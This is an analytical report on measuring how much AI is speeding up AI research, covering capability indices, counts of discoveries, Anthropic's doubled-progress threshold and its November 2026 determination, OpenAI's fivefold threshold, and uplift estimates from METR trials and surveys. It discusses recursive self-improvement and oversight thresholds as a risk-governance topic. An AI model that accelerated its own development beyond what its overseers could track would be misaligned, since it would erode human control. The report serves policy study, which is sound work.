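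The gap matters most for research judgement, where METR thought Mythos 5.1 was below expert level. If a developer's models improved twice as fast as before at programming but no faster at choosing research directions, an index that mostly measures programming would show a ratio close to 2. Whether AI research as a whole sped up would depend on how much of it had been limited by programming.

The index also measures only the pace of progress, and a model keeps its abilities when the pace drops. If a developer's rate of progress doubled for three years and then returned to normal, its ratio would return to 1, but its model would be far more capable than at the start. A threshold on the rate could show that a developer was running out of time to prepare, but the developer would need a second threshold, on the level of capability, to identify what to prepare for.

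### Separating AI from everything else

A higher ratio is a reason for concern about automated research only if AI caused it. The 2024 acceleration almost doubled the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to more use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. People could have achieved all of this without automated research, by having a good idea and spending more on it.

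In 2026 the possible causes are harder to separate, because developers hire researchers, buy chips and adopt better AI tools at the same time. METR examined hiring and chip purchases. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute for experiments may explain a lot of it. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if AI helps them produce ideas faster, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing. Karthik Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

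software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its experiment compute to match, progress doubles, since 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2. Doubling labour alone would raise progress by 46%, and doubling compute alone would raise it by 37%.

The share of the doubling attributed to AI depends on the comparison used. AI would have achieved 46% of the increase without the extra chips, but 63% of the increase would have disappeared without AI, because the chips alone would still have provided the other 37%. If the company bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused all of the increase.

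Tadepalli concludes that AI's share at Anthropic falls below 50% once one allows for growth in experiment compute. He infers this growth from the company's incentives, which is weaker evidence than a direct measurement. But METR's reasons for its 80% figure are redacted, and outsiders can't see whether it answered the same question. Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict compute for research, which would do less good if faster labour were responsible for nearly everything.

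The same kind of model relates the rate of progress to researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive to double the company's overall rate of progress.

### Counting discoveries

Another way to measure the rate of progress is to count discoveries by people and AI systems instead of using benchmarks. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, examines public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithm design for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, so Cunningham and Rush expect some mistakes remain.

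The change is clearest in cybersecurity. The table compares how many security flaws four software projects or companies disclosed. The last column is adjusted for how much of 2026 the data cover.

| Source | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 10.9 times |
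| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times |

More searching would find more flaws even if the models stayed the same, and people are spending far more on searches. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of model use for finding and fixing flaws. The additional flaws are also less serious on average. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

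Flaws that attackers use are closer than disclosed flaws to the harm a threshold is supposed to prevent, and their number has grown much more slowly. The security company VulnCheck counted 10% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of disclosed flaws grew by 45%. This is only partly reassuring, because attackers may start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

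In mathematics, the number of papers is easy to count but is a weak measure of how much anyone discovered. The number of new combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase since 2022 in the number of figures, tables or theorems that arXiv papers contain, and no fall in the rate of errors in theorems.

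Lists of famous unsolved problems are a better guide to importance, but they produce few data points. Mathematicians resolved 13 of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. Two more and half of another followed in the first part of 2026, some with AI. Cunningham and Rush considered the seven Millennium Prize Problems too sparse to use, since only one had a solution in August. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, found by its AI agents. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Two solutions in three months after one in 26 years is plainly an acceleration, but three events are too few to calculate a useful ratio.

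Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of their seven series on algorithms. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013. AI systems had contributed five improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, but these accounted for a fairly small share of its total progress.

One of the seven series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has since changed completely. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, and a lower exponent means less work. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to 2.3713. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that lowered it to 2.25. That step was about 50 times as large as the previous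 six combined, and the series gave no sign of it two months earlier. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent can't go any lower, so this series will show no further progress however capable models become.

METR found no acceleration in public work on algorithms in August, but in November it found that the pace inside Anthropic had doubled. The difference is still puzzling, though companies keeping their best methods secret may explain part of it. Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that AI developers are finding more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate without disclosing them. Developers also have stronger models than the public, and at least one developer, Anthropic, made its public model Claude Fable 5 less helpful to people trying to build frontier language models.

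An outside body could follow the public series easily, because it would not need to time experts or ask a company for permission. However, the most important discoveries for a threshold on AI research are those that developers make about training their own models. To count those, the body would need the developers' internal records. Anthropic said it made its redactions because the information could help competitors, and that reason would apply to nearly all of these records.

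## A doubled rate of progress as a threshold

A developer that uses its rate of progress as a threshold has to decide which multiple of the old rate is too fast. Anthropic chose 2, but the same rule could use 4 or 10. The company reaches its highest threshold for AI research if its models improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, or if AI could replace its whole research staff. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold because of its rate of progress.

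### What Anthropic counts as a doubling

Anthropic set out the current test in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. It has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress in AI's aggregate capabilities.
- The new rate is double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
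- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or higher general productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, a developer's training compute triples in a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in compute. These gains multiply, so two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), and a developer moving at double the rate would achieve that in one year. An 18-fold increase in a year would be only about 1.3 times the old rate.

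If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach the 81-fold increase. That gain would have taken three years at the old rate.

In February 2026, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling the productivity of its researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress.

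These two readings set very different thresholds. Cotra uses a formula like Greenblatt's, but gives equal weight to labour and experiment compute, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by 41%. In Anthropic's example, algorithms would become 4.7 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times, and overall progress would be only 21% faster. Reaching the 27-fold gain would take nine times the labour. Cotra starts from a range of 4 to 9 times and arrives at about ten after allowing for the easier ideas running out.

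Anthropic does not specify in the policy how it will measure aggregate capabilities. The policy's example uses effective compute, whereas METR's estimate of 1.9 is based on points on Anthropic's capabilities index. The two measures give the same multiple only if every ninefold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

### Two baselines

Anthropic's rate of progress must be double both a historical rate and a hypothetical one. The table uses invented rates, in index points per year, to show why both comparisons matter.

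| | Fastest past rate without AI help | Rate expected now without AI help | Actual rate | Doubled against both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 9 | 20 | Yes |
| Developer B | 10 | 4 | 10 | No |
| Developer C | 10 | 14 | 20 | No |

Developer C has doubled its historical rate, but it has also bought so many chips that it would have reached 14 points without AI. AI has therefore raised its rate by a factor of only 1.4.

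Developer B is the kind of case that led Anthropic to revise the test in July. Its progress would have slowed to 4 points a year without AI, but AI has kept it at 10. The threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Anthropic would not count Developer B as crossing it, because if other factors keep slowing progress while AI keeps speeding it up, the rate will most likely stay about the same.

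That purpose is reasonable, but a threshold for acceleration doesn't measure how much a developer depends on AI. AI is responsible for 60% of Developer B's progress, and the company could hardly stop using it. Developer B would already have crossed a threshold for dependence, even though it has not crossed the one for acceleration.

Anthropic has also changed the historical baseline. In February, it compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. It now uses the fastest sustained rate without AI help. This rate is harder to double because it can include the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, which automated research probably did not cause.

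### Expecting a doubling

Anthropic can meet the first condition by expecting a doubling, but the policy does not specify how soon the doubling must come or how confident the company must be. Suppose the ratio of the new rate to the old one is rising by 5% a month. A developer that counts only what it has observed will cross the threshold when the ratio is 2. If it looks six months ahead, it will cross at about 1.5, and if it looks a year ahead, at about 1.1. How far ahead a developer looks can therefore matter more than any of the measurement problems.

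The causal condition is easy to satisfy, because automation only has to plausibly explain much of the doubling. METR attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, which would clearly be enough, and Tadepalli's estimate of less than half might be too. But Anthropic introduces the test in stricter terms, as acceleration for reasons that "likely relate" to automation.

### The August risk report

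Anthropic first reported on the revised test in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering its models as of July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the decision from there through the company's public documents. In August, Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

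Whether the rate of progress has doubled could depend on whether a developer counts a minor release as a generation of models. Suppose its models gained 10 points a year, then 14 for reasons unrelated to AI, and now gain 20 with AI's help. If the 14-point period covered three generations, it becomes the baseline, and the current rate is about 1.4 times as fast. If it covered two, the baseline is still 10 and the rate has doubled.

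The August report also covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, or about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not bothered to give an internal research model a wide range of general skills. If so, a measure of aggregate capability will underrate the models that do most to speed up research. Their effect on later models would still show up in the index, but only after Anthropic had trained those models.

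METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15. Figures in the private version of the report implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

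These positions are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 40% can call it plausible and still think it probably did not happen. The policy requires only plausibility for the cause of a doubling, but it sets no standard of proof for the doubling itself. If plausibility were also enough for the doubling, METR's finding would mean that Anthropic had met the threshold in July.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

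Anthropic announced its later decisions in filings for its planned initial public offering. According to Zinner, the company warned investors in the first filing, on October 26, that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Outside estimates were rising as well. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its late-September system card for Opus 5.5. By early November, METR's estimate was 1.9. On November 6, Cotra wrote that, based on a reading of METR's assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

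Three days later, Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.2, concluding that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz objected strongly because METR had just estimated that progress inside the company was nearly twice as fast as before.

On November 10, the day after the date on the system card, Anthropic amended its filing again. It had now determined that it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. It also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

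Zinner thinks the system card and the filing can both be right, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where Anthropic's research is going. A single model has no rate of progress. At most, it can be the latest point on a trend or help the next models arrive sooner.

But the difference matters because some of the policy's commitments depend on particular models. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If only future models cross it, Anthropic could argue that this duty does not yet apply. Its commitments about competitors are less ambiguous, because some also apply when the company "will imminently develop" such a model.

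Anthropic's motives are harder to judge because the announcement appeared in a prospectus. A prospectus is a natural place to warn about risks, and investors may later complain if a company omits one. But investors may also see faster progress as good news. One week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth about $58 billion to $64 billion.

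Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as the current policy (Anthropic, 2026), so the company had not replaced the threshold it had just met or added a higher one.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

A developer cannot measure the current speed of its research directly from test scores, because the scores reflect research it did earlier. Suppose research becomes twice as fast on January 1, and the resulting improvements first reach finished models three months later. The developer measures its pace by the rise in its best score over the past twelve months. At the end of September, the measured rate is 1.5 times the old one. It reaches 2 only at the end of March the following year. By then researchers have worked at the faster pace for 15 months and made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace.

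A shorter measuring period would reduce this delay but make the result noisier. Looking ahead is another way to act sooner, and there is a good argument for doing so in Anthropic's case, because the company has admitted that it noticed an acceleration only afterwards, and its filing described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". Zinner likewise argues that if developers wait for a trend to become clear, their safety precautions will come after the work that needed them.

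The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not reveal which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had access to forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from passing them on. Readers can see that the company changed its assessment between November 9 and November 10, but they can't tell whether it had received new evidence.

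Forecasts by informed people can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A developer with the same expectation would have concluded the threshold was still far away. Letting developers rely on expectations can therefore delay a finding as well as bring it forward. The rule already allowed findings based on expectations in August, so on a literal reading Anthropic did not expect a doubling then, but did less than three months later.

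Publishing a few numbers would help. For example, a developer could announce that it is 80% confident its best score will rise by at least 20 points in the next year. Competitors would learn little about how it planned to do this, and outsiders could check the result a year later. That would be too late to test the first decision, but it would help people decide how much to trust the developer's next forecast.

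Even with an expectation, judgement is still needed near the threshold, where METR's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A cautious developer might act once the upper end of such an interval passed 2, as it does here, while a less cautious one might wait until the lower end did too. The policy leaves this choice to Anthropic, which determines for itself whether it has met the threshold.

Mowshowitz expects that a developer that technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing should not count. Anthropic did declare that it had met its own threshold, which counts against the most cynical version of his prediction, but it had revised the threshold's wording twice in the preceding seven months.

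### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement already uses a higher multiple. Either the fivefold speed-up or the superhuman research-scientist agent is enough to reach that level. OpenAI measures the speed-up by how long it takes to advance one generation of models, and gives the example of moving from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks.

In Anthropic's example, a fivefold rate of progress would multiply effective compute by 9⁵, or 59,049, each year. A developer could therefore go well past Anthropic's threshold without coming near OpenAI's.

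OpenAI's baseline is simpler because the pace of 2024 is fixed, so nobody has to estimate how fast the company would be moving without AI. Its unit of progress is less clear, because developers decide what to call a new generation. If OpenAI released smaller improvements more often, it might appear to produce generations faster without making more progress. Defining the unit as a fixed number of index points would avoid this.

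OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator and relies on the superhuman agent as the leading one. Anthropic applies a single multiple to both observed and expected progress. OpenAI's approach makes it easier to check whether the speed-up has happened, but any early warning has to come from a test for a superhuman agent, and OpenAI has not defined such a test.

### Thresholds at 4 or 10 times

A developer could also set thresholds at higher multiples. The next table extends Anthropic's example to these multiples, assuming that training compute still triples each year. The labour figures use Cotra's square-root rule, with no extra compute for experiments and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

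| Multiple of the old rate | Yearly gain in effective compute | Gain needed from algorithms | Research labour needed | Time to make one former year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81-fold | 27-fold | 9 times | 6 months |
| 4 | 6,561-fold | 2,187-fold | 49 times | 3 months |
| 5 | 59,049-fold | 19,683-fold | 81 times | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 3.5 billion-fold | 1.2 billion-fold | 361 times | 5 weeks |

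Progress at 4 times the old rate is imaginable for a year, but 10 times would probably run into limits. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁷ operations. After a 1.2 billion-fold improvement in algorithms, a single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish an equally good run in about 14 minutes. There must be a minimum amount of computing power needed, though nobody knows what it is. A developer could sustain 10 times the old rate for a month or two and then run out of improvements to find.

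Failure to cross a threshold would therefore not establish an upper bound on what the models can do. If progress peaked at six times the old rate and then slowed, the developer would never reach a threshold of 10, even if its models were far better than any human researcher.

If progress doesn't run into limits, the thresholds could arrive too close together to be useful. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the ratio grew by 15% a month, it would rise from 2 to 4 in five months, and from 4 to 10 in another six and a half. A developer that took six months to recognise each crossing would learn that the ratio had reached 4 when it was already above 9. Higher thresholds would have to depend on forecasts even more than the present one does.

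A threshold higher than double could also pick out the wrong developer. One developer might double its rate of progress for four years, while another quadruples its rate for one year. Only the second would cross a threshold of 4, although the first would make eight years' worth of progress and the second only four. A company that had fallen behind might also cross the threshold by using AI to reproduce its competitors' methods, even if its models were no more dangerous than those already on sale.

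A developer could deal with this by adding up its progress instead. It might set a threshold at ten years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, counted from the start of 2026, however long that took. This threshold would measure the level of capability, and it would not require anyone to time a human expert. It would still depend on the choice of scale and on having tests hard enough to keep measuring progress.

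The no-AI baseline gets harder to estimate as time passes. By 2029, it may be several years since anyone at a leading developer worked without substantial AI help. The developer will still know its past rate of progress, but it will have to guess how productive its staff would be with tools they no longer use. For a threshold at a higher multiple, it might be better to compare progress only with the past rate. That comparison would also count acceleration from buying more chips, which leaves the developer just as little time to prepare.

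Finally, the developer would need a reason to choose 4 rather than 3 or 6. It could base the choice on how long safety work takes. Suppose a new generation of models used to arrive every year, and the developer needs four months to test each one and build its safeguards. At three times the old rate, a new generation arrives every four months. At any faster rate, the developer would fall further behind with each generation, which gives it a practical reason to set the threshold at 3.

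This gives the multiple a meaning only for precautions that depend on time. If AI also made the safety work twice as fast, the developer could keep up until progress was six times as fast. If part of that work still had to wait for people to understand the results, the right multiple would be lower. The developer also couldn't use the multiple to decide how secure a particular model needs to be or how much freedom it should have, because these depend on what the model can do.

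## Uplift to research teams

A developer's rate of progress depends on its chips and staff as well as its AI. Uplift is a narrower measure because it covers only how much more, or how much faster, people produce with AI than without it. It could also give an earlier warning than test scores, which lag behind the research.

Estimates of uplift at Anthropic in 2026 range from about 1.5 to 12. The company's models improved during the year, which explains part of the gap, but people have also used "uplift" to mean several different quantities.

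### What counts as uplift

The simplest meaning of uplift is time saved on a task, but the result depends on which tasks are counted. METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code changes. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change per day. With AI, a code change also takes one hour, so the engineer produces 4 of each. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes.

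| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old mix of work | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.7 |
| Value of the output | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Time saved on the new mix of work | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 |

The first figure is too low because it ignores the benefit of doing more of the tasks that AI has made faster. The third is too high because it includes work that wasn't worth five hours of anyone's time. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that the value figure lies between the other two if people choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each.

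METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it take little effort. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic cites them as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. They were useful, but probably less so than four years of an engineer's normal work.

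Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "serial labor acceleration", a measure of how much extra research labour a whole company's AI is worth. The acceleration is X if the company would be equally productive if its employees lost all their AI tools but could do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times as fast.

One could instead ask how many times as many employees the company would need. A tenfold increase in staff is worth much less than a tenfold increase in speed, because ten people can't do a month's thinking in three days. Cotra uses tenfold uplift to mean that researchers get as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. She doubts that any number of new hires could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

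Anthropic's threshold concerns a further quantity, the speed of AI progress as a whole, which rises by less than research labour does.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 40 hours, of which 36 go to programming and 4 to deciding what to try. If AI makes the programming instant, the project still takes 4 hours. AI has eliminated 90% of the work, but the researcher finishes projects only ten times as fast. The general formula is:

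speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p / s)

Here p is the share of time spent on work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work. If p is 0.9, making programming 10 times as fast gives an overall speed-up of 5.3, and making it 100 times as fast gives 9.2.

The limit of 10 assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. They could instead run more experiments for each hour they spend deciding, and get more value from their time even if they decide no faster.

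Anthropic's engineers have clearly changed their mix of programming and other work. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per person per day as before they had coding agents. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) points out that this would be impossible if programming had taken half their time and every project still needed the same mix. Even if programming had become instant, they could at most have doubled their projects, and therefore their code.

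Kwa uses a standard economic formula to estimate how much this extra code is worth:

uplift = M^β

M is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent programming before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, uplift is 2.8. Kwa found that this estimate barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If code had become extremely easy to produce and stayed very valuable, people would have produced more than eight times as much.

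The result depends more on β, which Kwa set by asking colleagues and others what seemed reasonable. Uplift would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30% of their time programming, and 4.3 if they had spent 70%. AI may also write longer code for the same result. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines, though this figure is very uncertain. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after adjusting for longer code and for AI helping less with the most important code. Kwa's overall guess is 2.5, but this covers only coding agents, so any help with the rest of the job would raise it. Some colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

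### How much labour would double progress?

Cotra's calculation of November 2026 works back from the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's threshold to the labour needed for it. In Anthropic's example, where training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times, since the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

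Her square-root rule, which weights labour and experiment compute at 0.5 each, turns this into 4 to 9 times the labour if experiment compute stays the same.

The result depends heavily on these weights and on the share of progress that comes from algorithms. Redwood Research gives labour a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms, and concludes that doubling progress takes 5.3 times the labour. Kwa uses the same weight but leaves out training compute and gets 3.5 times. Redwood Research also considers weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how many times the original labour a company would need in each case.

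| Weight of labour | Algorithms contribute all progress | Two thirds | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

In April, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Its staff had put that uplift at about 4, so a doubling would require about 40. Redwood Research was very sceptical of so high a figure, but the value in the bottom right corner of the table is close to it.

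Better data could narrow the range. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can substitute for research compute. No company's AI multiplied its research labour tenfold in those years, so the records can't directly show what happens when labour grows that much faster than compute. Researchers with ten times as many ideas might spend most of their time waiting for compute to test them.

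Labour must also keep growing to sustain the faster pace, because the company uses up the easier ideas sooner. Suppose research labour used to grow 50% a year, which was just enough to keep algorithmic progress steady. At twice the pace, the company needs two years' growth every year, or 125% (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). If hiring still provides only 50%, uplift must also rise by 50% each year. This is why Cotra puts the present uplift at about ten, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

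A threshold on AI's contribution can also miss faster progress that comes from chips. Kwa imagines experiment compute growing eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. Algorithms would then improve 5.1 times as fast (8^0.45 × 3.5^0.55), but AI alone would only double the pace.

### Uplift that sustains itself

None of these calculations shows why an uplift of 10 should matter more than one of 8. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a better reason for choosing a number. It examines when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no more people or computing power, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration.

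In the basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, so it can help more with the search. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of discovery by 0.4% in the first way. It also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% increase in capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.5%. The total effect is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8%. Because this is less than 1%, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If each 1% increase in capability raised the pace by 0.9% instead, the total would be 1.12%, and growth would accelerate.

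Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the uplift engineers report, they calculate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched, but that the figure has been rising. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, and gains of 15% would multiply it by 4.

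A developer could use this as a threshold above the expert level, because it depends on how quickly uplift rises with capability. But the developer would need accurate measurements of uplift at two times. Suppose measured uplift rises from 2 to 6 while the index gains ten points. That is growth of 11.6% per point, well below the threshold. If the second measurement was too low and uplift had actually reached 9, the true growth is 16.2% per point, which is above the threshold.

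In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call these estimates very loose and a first draft. A threshold would depend on the most uncertain part, which is how much faster algorithms improve when models become more capable. The paper asks developers to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

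### METR's trials with developers

The best way to measure uplift is to assign access to AI at random. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on mature software projects they had known for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task.

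Before starting, participants predicted that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced that time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

This result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In 2025, METR described the trial as a snapshot of the AI of that time in one setting. But the developers mistakenly believed that they had been faster, which is still a reason to doubt what people say about their own uplift.

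METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the returning developers' time by 18% (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and the new developers' time by 4% (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR thinks both estimates probably understate the reduction.

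More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part withheld some tasks from the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, 70 of them take 9 hours and the other 30 take 1 hour, so AI cuts the total from 1,000 hours to 660, a 34% reduction. If the developer keeps those 30 tasks out of the trial, METR will measure a 10% reduction.

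Some of this had already happened in the first trial. A participant explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they did not submit important or daunting tasks, because they might have had to do them without AI.

The remaining tasks also became harder to time because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

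METR has considered giving everyone the same tasks, which would stop people from choosing what to submit. It could also assign each person to work with or without AI throughout, but then even more people might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay would help recruit people.

Records of people's work avoid the problem of refusal. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code to see whether they could provide an upper bound on productivity gains. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to do with AI, so they are likely to show larger time savings than people's earlier mix of work would.

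### What people say about their own uplift

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, such as how long they would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for a question about speed. On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 a year earlier and 2 at the time of the survey, and expected 2.5 a year later.

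These respondents were not a representative sample, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

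Anthropic's staff have reported higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The question asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

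Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had not explained what it meant by productivity or how people had answered the question. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, and believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4. To improve such surveys, Redwood would ask people who understand the different meanings of uplift, while METR would ask managers or productivity researchers.

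Cotra reported that by November, Anthropic staff were informally saying that internal models gave them about a 12-fold uplift. She found this surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten. But the agreement is weak evidence, because a wide range of uplifts would fit what METR observed. METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration was 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused all of the acceleration, algorithms used to provide half of progress, and labour has a weight of 0.5, that interval corresponds to an uplift of 4 to 21. The required uplift would be higher if the calculation accounted for easier ideas running out.

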